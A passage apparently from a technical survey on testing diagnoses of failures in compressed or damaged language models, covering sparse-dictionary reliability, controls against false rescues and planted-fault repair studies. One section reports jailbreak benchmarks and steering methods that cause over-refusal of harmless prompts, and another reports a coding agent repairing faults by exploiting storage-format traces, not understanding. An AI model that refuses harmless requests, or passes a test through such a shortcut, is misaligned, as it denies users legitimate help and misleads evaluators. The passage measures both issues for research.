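When the failing model is a compressed copy, the only available dictionary was usually trained on the original model. The copy's activations can still be split exactly into features and error, but the feature strengths may not mean the same thing as in the original.

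Duan (2026, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*) ran intact and compressed copies of two models on the same text and encoded both with the original model's dictionary. The compression was simple round-to-nearest quantization. Duan then correlated each feature's strengths in the two copies. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9 and counted as damaged if it was below 0.5. The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows.

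| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | In between | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 6 bits, perplexity had barely changed, but about half of the features no longer closely followed their original pattern. Pythia-70M showed a similar decline, with 98.3% of features surviving at 8 bits but only 14.5% at 4 bits.

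The apparent improvement at 7 bits is doubtful. The intact Gemma model had a perplexity of 459 on Wikipedia text, or 46 when each prediction had more context. Borobia and colleagues measured 17.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, on text from the same collection. Something may have been wrong with the Gemma evaluation, in which case a lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

A low correlation also has two possible explanations. Compression may have changed the information in the activation, which is what a rescue test is meant to detect. Or the information may still be there in a slightly different direction, which the old dictionary decodes incorrectly. Duan didn't test whether changing the affected features alters the model's answers, so the results can't distinguish these cases. Correlation also doesn't measure changes in overall strength. If compression halves a feature's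 activation on every token, the correlation stays at 1, even though restoring the feature could make a large difference.

Weak features were much less reliable than strong ones. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with only 5% in the bottom quarter. If a shortlist is full of weak features, many of their differences may therefore be rounding noise.

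Borobia and colleagues tested whether published dictionaries could still reconstruct the activations of pruned models. They used magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also considers how large each weight's inputs are.

| Model and share of weights removed | Variance left unexplained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, intact | 1.1% | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% by Wanda | 2.4% | 34,020 |
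| Gemma 3 1B, 50% by magnitude | 7.7% | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, intact | 26.7% | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 50% by Wanda | 37.3% | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 50% by magnitude | 53.3% | 303,290 |

They recommend keeping the existing dictionaries for models in which Wanda has pruned up to 50% of the weights. But in the second row, the dictionary still explains 97.6% of the variance in the activations of a model that can no longer predict text at all. A good reconstruction shows that the activations have a familiar form, but they may still hold the wrong information. Damaged activations can even be easier to reconstruct. When the researchers trained new dictionaries on pruned copies of Gemma 3, the unexplained variance fell from 36.7% in the intact model to 24.1% with 60% of the weights removed.

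They also matched directions between dictionaries trained on intact and pruned models, and reported that rare features survive best. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights removed by magnitude, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth.

Part of this pattern may come from the dictionary training. Two dictionaries for the same model shared only 1–4% of their features when they started from different random seeds, while dictionaries for an intact and a lightly pruned model shared 50–80%. The second comparison appears to have used the same seed for both dictionaries, so they would have started from identical directions. Rare features get fewer training updates and may have stayed closer to that shared starting point. Duan avoids this problem by using a single fixed dictionary and also found that features which are active more often were more vulnerable,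 so the tendency may be real even if the matching exaggerates it.

### Massive activations

Massive activations can also make reconstruction scores high. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream are enormous on certain tokens. These activations, which include the kind a super weight produces, are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction, and a dictionary can get an excellent score by reconstructing little else.

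If this direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share overall} \approx (1-w)\times\text{unexplained share of the rest}$$

Delisle and Tan found that $w$ was about 0.999 in Qwen2.5-7B. Their dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance not counted in $w$. The variance outside $w$ probably contains most of the information about a particular prompt, so the 33% figure matters more for a rescue test.

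Massive activations also affect which features look important. Most of the dictionaries in the study use TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per token. TopK doesn't penalise strong features, so a dictionary can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose a massive activation is (16, 0). A dictionary could represent it with two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at a strength of 10, because their second entries cancel. If the failing run lacks the massive activation and the experimenter restores only the first feature, the result is (8, 6), with a second entry that was in neither run.

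Removing one of these features does a lot of damage for the same reason, so they tend to come first in rankings based on removal. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

Delisle and Tan propose two main solutions. One is to remove the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back after decoding. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another dictionary from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The other is to keep an existing dictionary but leave out of the ranking any feature that points even slightly along the dominant direction (squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01). This excluded less than 4% of the features and gave similar results.

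They tested the corrected rankings with the experiment on singular and plural verbs, which is close to a rescue test. They took two sentences that differed in the number of the subject and copied five features from one to the other. To succeed, this had to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". Copying the same features from a sentence in which only another noun had changed had to leave the preference unchanged.

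| Model | Original ranking | Aligned features left out | Dictionary trained without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

The results for Gemma-2-2B, where massive activations are less dominant, show that restoring a few features can reliably change an answer. In the other three models, an experimenter using the original ranking would have concluded that the dictionary contained no useful features for this task. The low success rates in GPT-2 and Qwen remain unexplained, because correcting the ranking solved only a small part of the problem.

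The ranking problem probably didn't affect the clinical study, because its dictionary was trained with a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Dictionaries of that type shared 95–100% of their top 50 features in every model that Delisle and Tan tested.

### Rewording the prompt

Paired prompts with different wording create another risk. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and called a feature rare if it was active on 0.5–5% of inputs.

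In a dictionary with 12,288 features and 128 active at a time, common features stayed active 95.6% of the time but rare ones only 58.5%. The number of active features mattered more than dictionary size. Raising the number active at a time from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced how often rare features stayed active, from 64.5% to 49.7% on average.

The cause is the cutoff, which keeps only the 128 highest-ranked features active. In one example, a rare feature ranked 128th, 0.022 above the next candidate. When the sentence was paraphrased, the feature fell to 155th and became inactive, although the meaning was the same.

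This can produce a misleading rescue. Suppose the failing run's activation contains 3 units of a feature's direction, but the feature narrowly misses the cutoff. The code records a strength of 0, and the 3 units go into the reconstruction error. In the reference run, the feature passes the cutoff and has a strength of 3. The experimenter adds the apparent difference of 3 to the failing run, which now contains 6 units, twice as much as the reference. If the model now gives the correct answer, the doubled signal may be the reason. Comparing the two runs' encoder scores before the cutoff would show that the feature had hardly changed.

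Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in its paraphrases. On new texts, this raised the figure for rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. It made little difference in Gemma-2-9B. They measured the features on activations averaged over a whole text, so the effect might differ at single tokens, where most restorations take place. They also haven't shown that more stable features lead to better interventions.

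### Retraining the dictionary

Correcting for massive activations makes the most important features more reproducible, but not the whole dictionary. Even after the correction, only 44–68% of all features had a match in a dictionary trained from another seed. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier study of Llama-3-8B that found about 30%. Borobia and colleagues reported lower figures, 1–4%, partly because they required two features to be each other's best match.

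A feature that doesn't recur can still have a real effect on the model, because restoring it adds a definite vector to the activation. But it may not be the natural unit of explanation, since another dictionary might divide the same information among three features with different labels. Delisle and Tan describe other work that supports this view, which found that individual features often don't recur, but the spaces spanned by groups of them mostly do.

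An experimenter can check this by repeating the restoration with a second dictionary and comparing the vectors that the two dictionaries add, $\sum_{i\in S}\Delta a_i v_i$. If the vectors are similar and both rescue the answer, the missing information doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary, even if the feature labels do. If only one dictionary rescues the answer, its feature labels are weak evidence about why the model failed.

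## Controls that rule out a false rescue

Restoring parts of a model can bring back the right answer even if those parts had nothing to do with the failure. Suppose a compressed model fails on 100 inputs that the original gets right. An experimenter also collects 100 inputs that both models get right by similar margins. The experimenter splits the weights into 50 candidate parts of equal size, restores one at a time, and picks the part that rescues the most failures. For comparison, they restore the same number of randomly chosen weights, and repeat this several times.

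| What the experimenter restores | Failures rescued | Successes broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best candidate | 30 of 100 | 8 of 100 | +22 |
| Random weights (average) | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 | +12 |
| The best candidate, on 200 new inputs | 21 of 100 | 8 of 100 | +13 |

On the original inputs, the rescue rate is 30% and the control rate is 20%, so at most 10 percentage points of the rescue rate are specific to the chosen part. On new inputs, the difference between the two rates falls to 1 point.

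The net gain is also overstated, because the experimenter collected as many failures as successes. If the compressed model keeps three right answers for every one it loses, 100 failures come with 300 successes, and the best candidate breaks 24 of those successes. The net gain is then 6 on the original inputs and −3 on the new ones. This ratio is realistic, since the 4-bit Llama that Zhou and colleagues studied kept about 2.7 facts for every one it lost.

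### Random parts with the same budget

Random weights rescue 20 failures in the example because a failing set usually contains many borderline inputs, which almost any change can correct. The control has to match the restoration in more than the number of weights. If rounding barely changed the random weights, restoring them does almost nothing, and the chosen weights easily rescue more failures. A fairer control draws the random weights from the same layers as the chosen ones and matches the size of their rounding errors. When the control is noise instead, its distribution also matters, as the experiments with rounded activations showed.

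For an activation patch, the experimenter can paste in something irrelevant at the same place. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes such a test on models writing rhymes. When the researchers copied in an activation from a prompt with a different rhyme word, Gemma-3-27B rhymed with that word up to 96% of the time and Qwen3-32B up to 90%. A vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated prompt almost never had this effect. At every layer, the upper end of the 95% interval for these controls was 17% or less. The peaks come from a single pair of words, "fright" and "fear", while the controls combine several pairs, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

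A patch can improve the score by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a failing run usually gives a wrong answer a high probability, so anything that makes the predictions more uniform lowers that answer's probability and raises the logit difference. Suppose the right answer trails by 4 logits in the failing run and leads by 2 in the reference run. A patch that makes the predictions uniform leaves the two answers level, which gives a recovery fraction of 4/6, or 67%, although the patch has restored no ability to answer the question. Checking the right answer's own probability reveals this problem.

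Even rewording a question can produce apparent rescues. *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewords test questions without changing their meaning, includes an edit that swaps in easily confused words. This edit left each tested model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed around fifty answers per model. Someone who looked only at the questions a model had failed might mistake the edit for a repair.

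### Parts that help every input

A part that matters to nearly every prompt, such as a super weight, may rescue many failures without explaining why the model failed on these particular inputs.

The model already answers the comparison set correctly, so the experimenter can compare how much the restoration raises the right answer's log-probability in each set, rather than comparing accuracy. If it rises by 0.5 on the failures and by 0.5 on successes with similar margins, the part helps in general. If it rises by 0.5 on the failures and by only 0.05 on the successes, the part has more to do with these failures. The experimenter can also try the same restoration on unrelated failures. For example, restoring weights that supposedly explain failures on capitals shouldn't help equally with arithmetic.

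### Restorations that push towards one answer

If "yes" is the right answer to all 100 failures, any part that makes "yes" more likely will rescue some of them. The failing set therefore needs a mixture of right answers, and the comparison set should include inputs on which "yes" is wrong.

A patched activation can also carry the answer with it. Suppose a compressed model has lost the capital of France, and the experimenter pastes in a late-layer vector from the intact model. That vector may already contain "Paris", in which case the patch skips the part of the computation that failed. Values from unrelated inputs can show what the patch supplies:

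| Source of the values | What a rescue would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same question | The patch supplies something the failing run lacks |
| A different question with the answer "Paris" | The patch may only supply the answer |
| A question with another answer, such as "Tokyo" | Almost any healthy activation would do |

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) studies three models that answer questions about images, such as whether a photograph contains a certain object. In 68–91% of their errors, the logit lens showed the right answer as the top prediction in some middle layer. Zhang then replaced the residual stream at a single layer and position with one from a question that the model had answered correctly and that had a different right answer. Whichever layer and position was used, this corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3.

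Zhang's conclusion that the signal in the middle layers doesn't affect the final answer goes too far for yes-or-no questions. If the model wrongly says "no", the right answer is "yes", so a source with a different right answer is one where "no" was correct. Pasting in its signal supplies the same wrong answer. Such a source is a useful control beside a restoration that ought to work, but its failure to correct the model tells us little on its own.

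### The best of many candidates

The best candidate in the example rescued 9 fewer failures on new inputs. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores produces this drop even in a correctly run experiment like this one.

Suppose none of the 50 candidates is better than random weights, so each has a 20% chance of rescuing any given failure. Each candidate then rescues an average of 20 failures out of 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.2\times0.8}=4$. A candidate chosen in advance has only about a 1% chance of rescuing 30 or more. But if the candidates' results are independent, the highest of the 50 counts averages 29, and at least one candidate reaches 30 in 43% of searches.

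Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies it in systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the best one. With $K$ candidates and a fresh set of test inputs, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.25 for 50 draws. With no real differences, $h^2=0$ and the excess is $4\times2.25=9$ rescues.

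Suppose the candidates' true values differ, with a standard deviation of 3 rescues. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and $h^2=9/25=0.36$. The winner scores about 31 on average, but its true value is about 24, so it beats random weights by about 4 rescues instead of 11.

Testing the winner on held-out failures removes the bias. Alternatively, the experimenter can repeat the whole search with 50 random sets of weights and compare the two winners, which requires fewer failures but more computation.

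Holding out some failures matters less if the experimenter only wants to know which part to examine next. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out that the loss from a wrong choice depends on which option one picks, not on how accurately one estimates its effect. The experimenter can therefore use all the failures to rank the parts, as long as nobody reports the top-ranked part's score as the size of its effect.

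Even a single candidate can look too good if the experimenter reports it only when it seems to work. Suppose a restoration's true effect is a net loss of 4 correct answers, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 4. When the measured gain is positive, it averages about +2, which is 6 above the true effect.

A similar bias arises when the search is repeated for each failure, as when Han and colleagues tried every layer on each reworded maths problem. If a patch at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers had an independent 4% chance of correcting the answer, $1-0.96^{32}$, or 73%, of the problems would count as rescued by chance, which is about the share they rescued. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the true chance rate would be lower. Running the same search with irrelevant patches would measure that rate. A simpler fix is to choose one layer using half of the problems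 and test only that layer on the other half.

### A restoration study with several controls

Siyu Zhang (2026) combined most of these controls in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, but on image classifiers rather than language models. The main model, DeiT-III, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 100 classes, Zhang found a circuit in the intact model. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as hidden units and parts of attention heads, that still reproduces the model's decision about the class when every other node is set to its average value. A circuit contained about 15% of the nodes.

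Zhang then removed 70% of the model's weights with Wanda and didn't retrain it. For one class at a time, Zhang restored some of the removed weights that connect nodes inside that class's circuit. The restored weights were about 3.6% of the weights in the model's linear layers. Accuracy on the class whose weights were restored rose from 70% to 84%, averaged over the classes. The main score was the share of the lost log-probability that the restoration recovered.

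| Where the restored weights came from | Damage undone |
|---|---|
| The class's own circuit | 93% |
| Other classes' circuits | At most 42% |
| Random sets of nodes | At most 22% |
| Outside the circuit, matched for layer and pruning score | 8% |

Wanda uses the pruning score to decide which weights to remove. Matching this score rules out the explanation that the circuit's weights just had higher scores. The 8% comes from a stricter version of the experiment, which restored the same number of weights inside and outside the circuit in every layer and score band. In that version, the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage and did better than the control in all 100 classes.

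How much of the effect appears specific to the class's own circuit depends on the control. It is at least 71 points compared with random nodes, but may be as low as 51 compared with other classes' circuits. Circuits share nodes, so some of the restored weights probably serve many classes. The matched control's low result could also reflect how its weights are chosen, since they always come from outside the circuit, while random sets can overlap with it.

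The 93% is probably not due to luck in choosing the weights, because Zhang used training images to find the circuits before pruning and measured the damage on different images.

The study also tested weights chosen by the signed gradient score $g_i\delta_i$, measured in the pruned model. Restoring about three million of these weights raised the share of other classes' images assigned to the target class by 60 to 88 percentage points. In 25 of the 100 classes, the class's own log-probability fell below its value in the pruned model. The score treats each weight as if the rest stayed removed, which probably explains why restoring millions of them overshot.

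Under a rule Zhang had set to catch such cases, a restoration counts as a repair only if it raises the share of other images assigned to the class by at most one percentage point and lowers accuracy on those images by at most one point. The best score that passed this rule undid 65% of the damage, compared with 95% for the own circuit with the same number of weights.

A second classifier, DeiT-B, gave similar results, with 80% for a class's own circuit and at most 37% for other classes' circuits. But the study averages over whole classes, so it doesn't explain individual failures. The circuits also aren't unique. When Zhang repeated the search for one circuit, the two versions shared only 65% of their combined nodes. Restoring a circuit was enough to undo most of the damage, but a somewhat different set of weights might do equally well.

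### Collateral damage near the failure

A general comparison set can miss damage to a model's behavior on inputs that closely resemble the failure. *PatchBench* measures this kind of damage for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful help it should refuse. It started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, filtered out the unsuitable ones, and ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open models. It kept 50 clear failures per model, 400 in total.

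For each failure, another language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request in different words, in another language or with altered spelling and punctuation. Five keep the structure of the prompt but ask for something harmless, and five use its alarming words in a harmless question. The benchmark has two scores: the share of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the tested model refuses, and the share of the 10 harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. An automatic classifier identified the refusals and agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92.6% of a sample.

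The researchers tested four steering methods on four of the models. These methods carry the same risk as rescue tests, although the values they add don't come from a successful run on the same input. AST adds a refusal direction on every prompt, while CAST adds it only when a prompt resembles known harmful ones. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength to each prompt, and AlphaSteer learns a change that should disappear on harmless prompts. The table shows averages over the four models, including the change in accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

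| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 points |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 points |

AST performs best on harmful prompts, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless ones. MMLU is not a reliable test for this problem. CAST lowered MMLU scores the least, but it caused about twice as many unnecessary refusals as AlphaSteer. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points and the share of harmless prompts not refused by 26.3 points.

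The first row also gives a control rate. Without steering, the models already refused about 30% of the harmful prompts, even though each group started from a prompt they had failed to refuse. Rewording alone therefore prevented many of the failures, so AST's specific effect is about 60 points rather than 90.

Testing both kinds of harmless prompt helps identify what a method responds to. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B mostly kept answering harmless questions that contained alarming words, but it often refused harmless prompts with the same structure as the jailbreak. The ranking of methods may not carry over to other models. In the much larger Llama-4-Scout, AlphaSteer caused the most unnecessary refusals, and AST was among the methods that caused the fewest.

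A rescue test can use the same design. If a compressed model can no longer name the capital of Mali, the restoration should also help it answer rewordings of the question. Its answers to questions about other capitals, or about Mali's currency, should stay the same.

### Redundant parts and backups

Controls can also correct the opposite mistake of dismissing a part because restoring or ablating it has no effect. When parts are tested one at a time, only restoring them reveals two parts that are each enough for the answer, and only ablating them reveals two parts that are both needed.

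*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between what restoration and ablation find to sort the parts of a model into three types of gate. Parts that can replace each other form an OR gate, and only restoration finds them. Parts that are all needed form an AND gate, and only ablation finds them. Parts that each contribute a separate amount form an ADDER gate, and both tests find them. In the paper's experiments, OR gates typically linked backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often connected different functions that were all necessary. The sorting works only if the two tests are equally sensitive. If restoration uses a stricter threshold, it misses some ADDER parts, which then look like AND parts.

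Gradient estimates have a bigger problem with AND gates. If the score is $A\times B$ and both are 0 in the failing run, the gradient for each is 0, so attribution misses both. Restoring candidates in pairs would find them, but 50 candidates make 1,225 pairs. If every pair were useless and had an independent 20% chance of rescuing each failure, the best pair would still rescue about 34 of 100 failures by chance. A search over pairs therefore needs held-out failures even more than a search over single candidates does.

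Han and colleagues attribute their failed patches in Mistral and Qwen to redundant pathways. This explanation makes sense only if the error travels along several routes and any one of them can spoil the answer, so every route must be free of the error for the model to answer correctly. If "redundant" instead meant that either of two healthy signals was enough, restoring one would have worked.

Real backups compensate less fully than those in an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in the name-completion task, removing a head that copies the right name causes other heads to take over its job. They cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 3 logits to the right name's lead would lower the lead by only 0.9 logits.

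Backups can make a rescue look small for the same reason. Suppose compression damages the main head but leaves its backups intact, so they already supply 2.1 logits. Restoring the head adds 3 logits, but the backups then stop supplying their 2.1, so the lead grows by only 0.9. If compression had damaged the backups too, restoring the head would add nearly the full 3. To measure the head's own contribution, the experimenter can hold the backups at their values from the failing run while restoring the head.

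Suppressing components cause the opposite error, since leaving them damaged inflates the recovery fraction and can make an incomplete diagnosis look complete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One partial solution they mention is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises any difference from the reference run's predictions:

$$D = \sum_t p_{\text{ref}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(t)}{p_{\text{patched}}(t)}$$

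Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 0.70 in the reference run, 0.45 in the failing run and 0.95 after the restoration. The divergence from the reference is 0.13 before the restoration and 0.32 after it, so the restoration corrects the answer but moves the model's predictions further from the reference. The divergence also counts differences unrelated to the task, which is its drawback.

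### Which controls a claim needs

| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| Restoring these parts brings back right answers | Count answers under the rule that defined the failures, and check that the right answer's own probability rises |
| They do so better than other parts would | Restore random parts from the same layers, with equal numbers and similar errors |
| They are the best of the candidates tested | Test the winner on held-out failures, or compare it with the winner of an equally large random search |
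| They matter to these failures in particular | Compare the effect on successes with similar margins and on unrelated failures |
| The restored values contain what this input was missing | Copy values from unrelated inputs with the same right answer and with a different one |
| The restoration repairs the model | Count breakages in realistic proportions, including on inputs that closely resemble the failures |
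| The intact model needs these parts | Ablate them in the reference run, alone and together with possible backups |
| A part is not involved | Restore it together with others, and ablate it in the reference run |
| The restored run works like the reference run | Compare the full predictions, and check for suppressing parts that are still damaged |

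## Testing diagnoses against planted faults and lasting repairs

Nobody knows the true cause of a natural failure in advance, so even a rescue that passes every control can't be checked against a known answer. To test their diagnostic method, researchers can damage a model in a known place and see whether the method locates the damage. They can also turn a diagnosis into a permanent edit and test the edited model on inputs that weren't used to make the diagnosis. Several studies from November 2026 did one or both, mostly by having one language model write code that reads and changes the weights of another.

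### One damaged matrix

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, damaged a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. They overwrote eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random noise with 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal weights. This cut the model's accuracy on 200 maths problems from 58.5% to zero. The researchers then gave the intact model tools for reading and running the damaged copy, and told it only that some values had been corrupted.

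The model first examined the activations, which grew steeply through the layers. It therefore suspected the earliest layers, but its first edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in layer 30's MLP matrix and at most 162 times the median in every other matrix. The model capped all weights in that matrix, and in 19 matrices from layers 0 to 10, at 15 times the median.

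This repair raised accuracy to 33.0%. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the layer-30 matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, close to the intact model's. The changes to the other 19 matrices left the copy broken when applied alone and lowered accuracy by 22 points when combined with the useful change. The model's own test didn't reveal this harm because it compared the whole edit with the damaged copy, which got everything wrong. A successful repair can therefore include harmful changes that only separate tests reveal.

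The diagnosis was correct but easy, because a fault this large shows up in a simple scan of weight sizes. Weaker noise didn't break the model.

The repair also didn't restore the original weights. By a rough calculation, capping set more than 90% of the values in the damaged rows to the cap, with whatever sign the noise had given them. The model recovered because the error was now about 20 times smaller, so the original contents of those rows can't have mattered much. A rescue test that copied the original rows back would also have succeeded, and someone might have concluded that the model had been missing the information in them. Setting the rows to zero in the failing model would help check this. If that also rescues the answers, the problem was harmful values in the rows rather than missing information.

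### Traces in the number format

The way an experimenter plants a fault can also reveal it. Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, studied two small models that answer questions about images, SmolVLM-256M and LFM2-VL-450M. To damage them, Aluguvelly multiplied a quarter of the rows in the matrix connecting vision to language by constants, added noise to 1% of the weights in a vision matrix, and reversed the sign of some rows in the language model. A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the damaged weights, 16 labelled examples and a limited number of accuracy scores.

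The agent raised SmolVLM's accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, slightly above the 83.3% it had before the damage. In 13 of 14 sessions across the two models, the agent restored every rescaled weight to its exact original value.

It could do this because both models' original weights use bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but Aluguvelly stored and damaged them as 32-bit numbers, so the last 16 bits of every intact weight were zero. Multiplying a weight or adding noise to it made some of those bits nonzero.

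The same thing happens with decimals. Suppose every weight has two decimal places and someone multiplies one row by 1.4. A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.518, and the third decimal place shows that it is damaged. Dividing the row by 1.4 returns every entry to two places, which identifies 1.4 as the factor. Neither step requires knowing what the weights compute.

To remove this trace, Aluguvelly rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. The models gave the same answer to every test question as before, so the failure hadn't changed, but the agent could no longer repair them. Aluguvelly then marked the damaged weights in the rounded copies by moving each one by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, at most 0.00000012. As a control, Aluguvelly marked the same number of undamaged weights in other copies.

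| Version of the damaged weights | SmolVLM accuracy | LFM2-VL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 38.5% → 83.9% | 55.5% → 72.5% |
| Rounded | 38.5% → 38.8% | 53.8% → 57.5% |
| Rounded, damaged weights marked | 46.9% → 72.9% | 47.9% → 76.0% |
| Rounded, healthy weights marked | 46.9% → 45.8% | No valid edit |

The starting points differ because the rows don't all use the same checkpoints and questions, and each marked LFM2-VL result comes from a single session. Even so, marks far too small to affect any answer were enough to bring the repairs back.

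Without the marks, some of the agent's gains were unrelated to the fault. One rounded copy of LFM2-VL answered "no" to 94 of 96 questions. The agent strengthened the input vectors for "yes". The model then answered "yes" 62 times, and its accuracy rose by 8.3 points.

Rounding doesn't remove every trace. Multiplying the whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding never gives 2, 5 or 9, and rescaled weights have similar gaps. A hint to look for unusual patterns in the stored digits raised the agent's score on rounded copies of SmolVLM by 19.7 points, compared with 0.7 points for an irrelevant hint. In LFM2-VL, where some factors were as large as 5.15, the agent found the rescaled rows by their size in most sessions without a hint, but it never found the noise. Swapping two columns leaves neither kind of trace, because the matrix still contains the same values. The agent never found swapped columns unaided.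 When told that columns had been swapped, it undid 1,531 of 1,536 swaps in SmolVLM, but the same hint didn't help in LFM2-VL.

Aluguvelly recommends that repair studies report the number format and include a rounded control, in which the experimenter rounds the damaged weights to the model's original format, confirms that the model still fails in the same way, and repeats the diagnosis. This control wouldn't have made the fault in Qwen3.5-27B harder to find, since a weight 1,397 times the median is still conspicuous after rounding. Faults that preserve the sizes of the weights, such as swaps, are a stricter test.

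A rescue test makes cheating even easier because it uses both the original model and the damaged one. If the experimenter damages 1,000 weights and changes nothing else, subtracting one model from the other identifies all 1,000. Any score that multiplies by the difference, such as $g_i\delta_i$, is zero for every other weight. A fairer test would plant the fault in a 4-bit copy, where nearly every weight already differs from the original, and add equally large changes elsewhere that don't affect the answers. The score would then have to distinguish the harmful changes from the harmless ones.

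### Repairs that leave the fault in place

A lasting repair that works does not prove that the diagnosis behind it was right. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) could check the diagnosis because they had planted the fault and kept the original weights. They used five small language models and a task of completing a sentence with the right adjective, such as "hot" or "cold". In each model, they altered 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in two layers, pushing the output towards hesitation words and away from the right answers.

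Their main repair estimates the direction of this push and removes everything along it from chosen columns, including any part of the original weights that lay in that direction. If a column was originally (1, 2) and the fault added (3, 0), the repair gives (0, 2) instead of (1, 2). They therefore measured weight error as well as accuracy. A weight error of 0 means the repair restored the original weights exactly, and 1 means the repaired weights are as far from the originals as the damaged weights were.

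They compared a fixed rule for choosing the columns and direction with choices made by a language model that could test several candidates. They also tried LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the weights and trains small matrices to add to them. The table covers the three models that generate text, with the weight error in brackets.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Fixed rule | Language model's choice | LoRA |
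|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 75.0% | 2.1% | 74.5% (0.07) | 74.5% (0.07) | 87.0% (1.01) |
| Pythia-70M | 70.3% | 0% | 66.1% (0.07) | 65.6% (0.07) | 0% (1.40) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.6% | 0% | 54.2% (0.17) | 76.6% (0.06) | 89.6% (1.18) |

The fixed rule did as well as the language model except in Qwen, where one of three sessions accounted for the whole difference. Most of the recovery therefore came from the mathematical operation that both methods used.

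Fine-tuning with LoRA made SmolLM2 and Qwen better at the task than they were before the damage, but it taught them to work around the planted fault rather than removing it. A random edit can also look like a repair. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, a random search raised accuracy from 65.1% to 70.8%, above the original 65.6%, but moved the weights further from their original values than the fault had.

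Aluguvelly found the same thing when training SmolVLM's damaged matrix directly. Training gained 36.5 points on the rounded copies, almost twice as much as the agent with the hint, but brought the matrix no closer to the original. The row patch for OLMo-1B had also compensated for a deleted weight without restoring it. A lasting repair is therefore evidence for a diagnosis only if the same repair works less well elsewhere.

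### RESCUE and the missing random control

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tried to repair natural errors by training only the weights they had linked to those errors. They worked with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each wrong answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote a corrected version that changed as little as possible. The method then has four steps:

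1. Freeze the weights and give every row of the MLP matrices an on/off switch. Train the switches to make the corrected answers more likely while preserving answers that were already right.
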